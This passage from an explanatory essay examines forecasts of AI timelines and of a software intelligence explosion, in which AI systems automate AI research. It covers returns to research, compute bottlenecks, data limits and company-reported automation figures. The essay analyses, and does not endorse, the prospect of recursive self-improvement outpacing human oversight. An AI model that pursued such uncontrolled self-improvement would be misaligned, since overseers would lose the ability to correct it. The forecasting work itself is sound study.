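The last row uses the rate that the 2024 study of language models estimated for 2012 to 2023. Using this rate instead of Cotra's slower one makes the date 12 years earlier. The date also depends on the choice of anchor. With a halving time of three years, raising the requirement a thousandfold moves the date from 2048 to 2061.

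Cotra's assumptions about hardware and spending have been fairly accurate so far. They imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, released that July, used 5 × 10^26. Her assumed rate of software progress now looks too low, although the measured rates come from tasks that models could already do, and part of the measured gain appears only at large scale.

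Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that forecasting from biological anchors repeats Moravec's mistake. He argued that the amount of computation a brain performs is little guide to how much an unknown future algorithm will need. The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, which partly supports his objection. But forecasters who reject the anchors still need another basis for a date, and expecting AI to arrive when someone has the right idea does not give them one.

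In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. She now thought that AI able to automate research would be transformative enough, which is a lower bar, and that training might not need tasks as long as she had assumed. Progress had also been faster than she expected. In a November 2023 discussion, she gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, which would be about 2036, though for a somewhat different event. Most of these changes came from judgements about AI rather than new data on the brain or chip prices.

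### Whether scaling is giving way to research

Ilya Sutskever co-created AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was now returning to research, but with big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do, and argued that the field was short of ideas because companies had all followed the same approach.

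Sutskever's own examples are AlexNet, which used two GPUs, and the Transformer, which used no more than a few dozen. They show that important ideas can be tested with little compute, but not that scale was unimportant in the first period. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the compute in training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. The Transformer belongs to the age of research, but most of its advantage appeared only in the larger runs that followed. He also has a commercial reason to believe that a company with less compute can win.

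Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker reach a nearly opposite conclusion in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They study METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In simplified form, their model says

growth of horizon = k × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency).

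They also assume that researchers improve algorithms by using compute for experiments, so efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute alone. If compute slows from quadrupling every year to doubling, a horizon that doubled every 7 months will double every 14. Going from two-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, requires 6.4 doublings, which take 3.7 years at the old rate and 7.5 at the new one.

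Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, Whitfill and colleagues found that models would reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks seven years later than the simple trend implies. The main weakness, as with experience curves, is that compute and the length of tasks models could complete both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of compute. They offer some experimental support but describe it as limited. Their model also assumes that AI cannot speed up software research without more compute.

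The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, is the broadest recent measure of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. An Epoch AI analysis from September 2026 gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 for that model in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, an increase of about 16 points a year.

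So far there is no sign of the slowdown expected if scaling had stopped working and no new idea had replaced it. The faster growth since 2024 roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which is some evidence that new methods caused it, but training those models also takes compute. Both sides would predict a steady trend while companies add compute and researchers together.

A break in either trend, compute or the index, would be more informative. If a shortage of electricity or money slowed the growth of compute, and the index slowed in proportion within a year or two, that would favour Whitfill and colleagues. The evidence would favour Sutskever if the index flattened while compute kept growing and then recovered after a specific new method, or if a company with much less compute took the lead and held it without copying a stronger model. For Yudkowsky's view, the ten-year test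 would again be too strict, because at 15 points a year it would require a jump of about 150 points, and the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was about 41. A single model 30 points above the trend, or two years ahead of it, would already be unlike anything in the index so far. Checking most of these cases would require companies to publish how much compute they use for training and for experiments.

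## Forecasts of AI systems doing AI research

AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. Some forecasters expect these systems to take over most or all of AI research, so that a company would have as many automated researchers as its chips could run. If progress comes mainly from trying new combinations of methods, more automated researchers should find more of them. If progress also requires more compute, a shortage of hardware will soon limit what they can do, much as the money available to test ideas limits inventors in Weitzman's model.

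Forecasters usually study a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating although the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Companies do keep buying chips, but holding the number fixed shows what extra AI researchers could do without them. Many writers call the feedback from AI models to better AI models "recursive self-improvement". Two researchers at METR note that some people use this term for any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause explosive growth.

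### Returns to software research

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, summarise the feedback in one number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the number a company can run is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1). With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work and 35% longer. With r = 1.3, it takes 1.7 times as much work and 15% less time. If the first doubling takes six months:

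| Doubling | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 8.1 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Third | 10.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Fifth | 19.7 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| All five | 59 | 30 | 22 |

Duplicated work would make these changes more gradual, but the threshold would still be r = 1. With r = 1.3, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, which is impossible. Davidson and Houlden therefore make r fall as software approaches a limit. They guess that this limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the first AI systems able to automate all AI research.

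Economists estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. The same calculation gives an r of about 5 for chip density, even though Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen 18-fold. So r can exceed 1 even when ideas are getting much harder to find.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones, including those from work on chess programs in *Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) and from an Epoch AI analysis, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

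| Source | Main evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1, and it may be too high for a company with fixed compute. AI companies were adding both compute and researchers during the period when these gains occurred. If both grew at the same rate and each accounts for half the gains, doubling the researchers alone gives half as many doublings of efficiency, and 1.89 falls to 0.95. Whether r exceeds 1 can therefore depend on how much past progress one attributes to researchers rather than compute. Davidson and Houlden reduced their estimate for this reason,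 but also raised it because they expect AI researchers to become smarter as well as more numerous.

Their simulation starts when an AI company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times faster at first, with a median of 8. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say guesswork strongly affects the results.

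### More researchers with the same compute

To include compute as a separate input, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is human and automated research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

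Suppose γ is 0.5, and compute (K), labour (L) and research effort (F) all start at 1. Labour then rises 100-fold while compute stays the same. With σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so research effort roughly doubles, to F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98. With σ = 2, the exponent is 0.5, so research effort rises about thirtyfold, to F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² = 30.25.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
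|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. At σ = 0.8, that ceiling is 16 times the starting level, which still allows a large temporary speed-up.

Whitfill and Wu combine this function with an equation for the growth of software efficiency, A:

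dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ.

The constant θ sets the overall speed, φ describes how past progress affects the next discovery, and λ allows for duplicated work. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which is the same as r > 1 when φ is below 1. If σ is below 1, F eventually stops growing, and an explosion requires φ > 1. Discoveries would then have to make later ones so much easier that a fixed human staff could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. Davidson and Houlden assume σ is exactly 1, so in their model extra researchers always help, though less than proportionally.

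### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, the companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

But useful experiments may need to grow with the size of the best models. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of experiments near the size of the best models, which they calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

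An example with invented numbers shows how the same facts can support both conclusions. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and companies use 100 times more of it per researcher. Since 100 is 10², σ is 2. But if training runs have also grown 1,000-fold, an experiment of that size costs 100 times more relative to wages, and each researcher can run only a tenth as many. Use has fallen 10-fold after a 100-fold rise in price, so σ is 0.5. Compute's share of the budget rises equally in both calculations, but the first attributes the rise to companies buying more compute as it got cheaper, and the second to experiments becoming more expensive.

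The data are too weak to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The companies' research compute was mostly unknown, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. Calculating the price of compute differently also lowered the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold.

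*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The categories may not match those in the news report, but the gap between the two figures shows how poorly outsiders know this ratio. The paper suggests that AI companies could randomly vary how much labour and compute their research teams receive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

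### The compute needed to use a discovery

A shortage of experiment compute slows the discovery of new methods, while a shortage of training compute can stop a company from benefiting from scale-dependent innovations it has already discovered. Even automated researchers that could perfectly predict the result of every experiment would be limited by training compute.

Most forecasts implicitly assume that capability depends on C = A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Better methods can then replace compute without limit. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

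C = min(A, T) × T.

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, leaves C at 10,000. If T then rises to 1,000, C rises to a million. An automated laboratory could therefore accumulate excellent methods that make little difference until it gets more chips.

The real effect is more gradual than this, but probably large. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results of Gundlach and colleagues as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. Measured in doublings, progress at small scale is a little under half as fast. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly suggests that progress in methods might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, lowering Davidson and Houlden's median from 1.2 to 0.6. The essay predicts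 that a shortage of data would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but says that this shortage of compute very plausibly could.

One reply is that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that used their existing compute more efficiently, as DeepSeek's engineers did when they couldn't buy the best chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible. But DeepSeek still used a great deal of compute, and nobody knows how many good small-scale methods are left to find.

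### Choosing better experiments and running smaller ones

Researchers can also save compute by choosing experiments more carefully, just as a better ranking of candidates can reduce testing in the models of Agrawal and colleagues. There is some evidence that AI could help make these choices in AI research. Favaro and Clark (2026), in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the win rate doesn't measure how many experiments better decisions would save.

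Researchers could also test ideas on small models. If an experiment using a thousandth of the compute is equally informative, a laboratory with enough compute for ten full-sized experiments can run 10,000 small ones instead. Whitfill and Wu consider this possibility and find that a fixed reduction in compute per experiment, however large, doesn't change whether an explosion occurs. To change that, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Such predictions are hardest for methods whose value changes with scale, and Kaplan and colleagues' rule was mistaken partly because they relied on small test models.

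### Gains from data

Better data can improve a model without extra training compute, so it might offer another way around the limit, but it might also run out. Forethought distinguishes between the quantity of data, its quality, and its coverage of different skills.

The quantity of data is probably the least serious problem for a software intelligence explosion. Better software needs less compute and data to reach the same capability, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Improving the quality of data is harder. Much of the recent improvement came from filtering text that people had written or paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they will have to produce better examples than any person could, which may mean using scarce compute to think for longer.

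An AI system may also be worse at improving a design it invented than one it learned from people. Current models understand the Transformer well because people have written many tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, none of this material will exist for the new design. The system could write new training material, but this would take time and compute.

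Forethought argues that these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it, because they would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. In the table for r = 1.3, making each doubling take 50% longer changes the first three times to 9, 7.7 and 6.5 months, so each doubling is still faster than the last. This argument holds if better data stays harder to produce by a constant factor, but not if that factor grows with each improvement or if gains from data run out. Historical estimates of r include gains from data, and in the grid experiment on recipes and text collections, data accounted for at least half of the doublings in efficiency. If gains of that size stopped, r could fall by half or more. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion, though this is its judgement and not a measured result.

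### Apples within reach

The forecasts so far assume that enough automated researchers can do anything a human researcher can. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop this assumption. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, whereas people can eventually reach them all. The share of apples left on the tree is

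λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are spending on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which humans and agents find apples. These rates are unrelated to the r in the feedback condition. Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as humans for the same money, so that r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1.

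| Amount spent | Picked by agents alone | Picked by humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 30 | 40% | 95% |

Agents do better on small budgets and humans on large ones. Raising spending on agents from 5 to 10 adds only about 0.3 percentage points. The best plan is to use agents until their returns fall to the human level, then switch to humans. A more capable agent can reach another set of improvements, so each new generation brings a burst of progress that soon fades.

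Cunningham and Shetty cite as evidence a March 2026 experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on the training program for a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes. Roughly 20 were useful, and together they made training about 11% more efficient. Most of these were adjustments to settings. The gain was real, since Karpathy had missed these changes himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research. In METR's later test on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

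Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's contribution to such problems is worth about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another, both based on a loose reading of the evidence. Their static model assumes a fixed number of apples, whereas in models of recombination each new component creates more possibilities, some of which agents might reach. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries create new possibilities. If agents' discoveries do too, the returns to agents' work may fall more slowly than the model implies. Agents could even cause an explosion without human help if each generation improved the next by more than its predecessor had improved it.

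Fast progress on one part of AI training can also have a limited effect if other parts don't improve. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the compute, and agents make one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary spurts of progress like this because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others.

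### How strong is the feedback now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines the whole loop into one condition. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort;
- the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% increase in AI capability;
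- the percentage increase in AI capability from a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and treat each extra point as multiplying capability by e (about 2.7). On this scale, they estimate the last quantity at 6.5. They set the return to research at 1, assuming that efficiency and effort both triple every year. Research effort must then rise by at least 1/6.5 (about 15%) for each point on the index.

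Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the feedback were at the threshold, this improvement would have raised research effort about twelvefold. Anthropic's staff reported in a 2026 survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is still below the threshold. They also think the feedback has been getting stronger, so an average over the whole period may understate its current strength.

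Their conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. One estimate they list, which includes all stages of training, is that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. Using it raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7%, which is below the 9% a point implied by the fourfold gain. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which over the same 16 points would be 2–4% a point, below either threshold. In the notes published by METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

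Tadepalli objects to measuring research effort as a single quantity, because doing so implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace a brilliant AI researcher. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of compute can do on tasks AI can perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can perform. An explosion needs both to improve quickly, because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and the same compute has to cover more tasks if only capability does.

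The central estimates are 1.07 for returns to efficiency and 3.45 for returns to capability, and both must exceed 1. Both did in 49% of simulations that drew inputs from the range of published evidence, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. The 49% result does not address Whitfill and Wu's objection, because the model leaves out experiment compute and its automated researchers never wait for experiments.

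### What the AI companies report

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of how much research its AI does. Favaro and Wright (2026), in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it took. They reported that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and didn't publish the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the figure.

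Tadepalli's formula gives a rough idea of what 26% might mean. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, a fixed human staff limits research to 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)) times its original level, even with unlimited compute to run the AI, where σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. With α at 26%, the limit is 1.35 times the original level if tasks can't substitute for each other, and about 2.2 times with Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61. Anthropic separately reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, which is consistent with such limits. The limits rise quickly with α, however, and at 80% they would be 5 and about 62 times the original level. The calculation ignores Claude's help with tasks it doesn't lead.

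The same data can test Tadepalli's forecast of automation. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At the doubling rate Tadepalli uses, the human share should have fallen from 99% to about 28% in six months, but in Anthropic's figures it fell only to 74%. The two measures are not quite comparable, because leading a task is a stricter standard than being able to do it half the time. Still, companies may automate their research more slowly than tests of their models suggest.

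OpenAI's evidence also suggests that people remain necessary. The company said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. How much this matters depends on how long each intervention took. A researcher could supervise many agents if each needed a five-minute correction, but not if each needed an hour of redesign. The figure also excludes failed tasks.

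Other reports show that AI companies are using AI much more, but not how much faster their models are improving. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is closer to a measure of progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of AI progress. If so, and if AI had made software research advance four times as fast, overall progress would be 2.5 times as fast, and the index would rise about 37 points a year instead of 15. It actually rose at a rate of about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. But new methods take months to reach released models, so an acceleration that began in mid-2026 might not show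 up yet.
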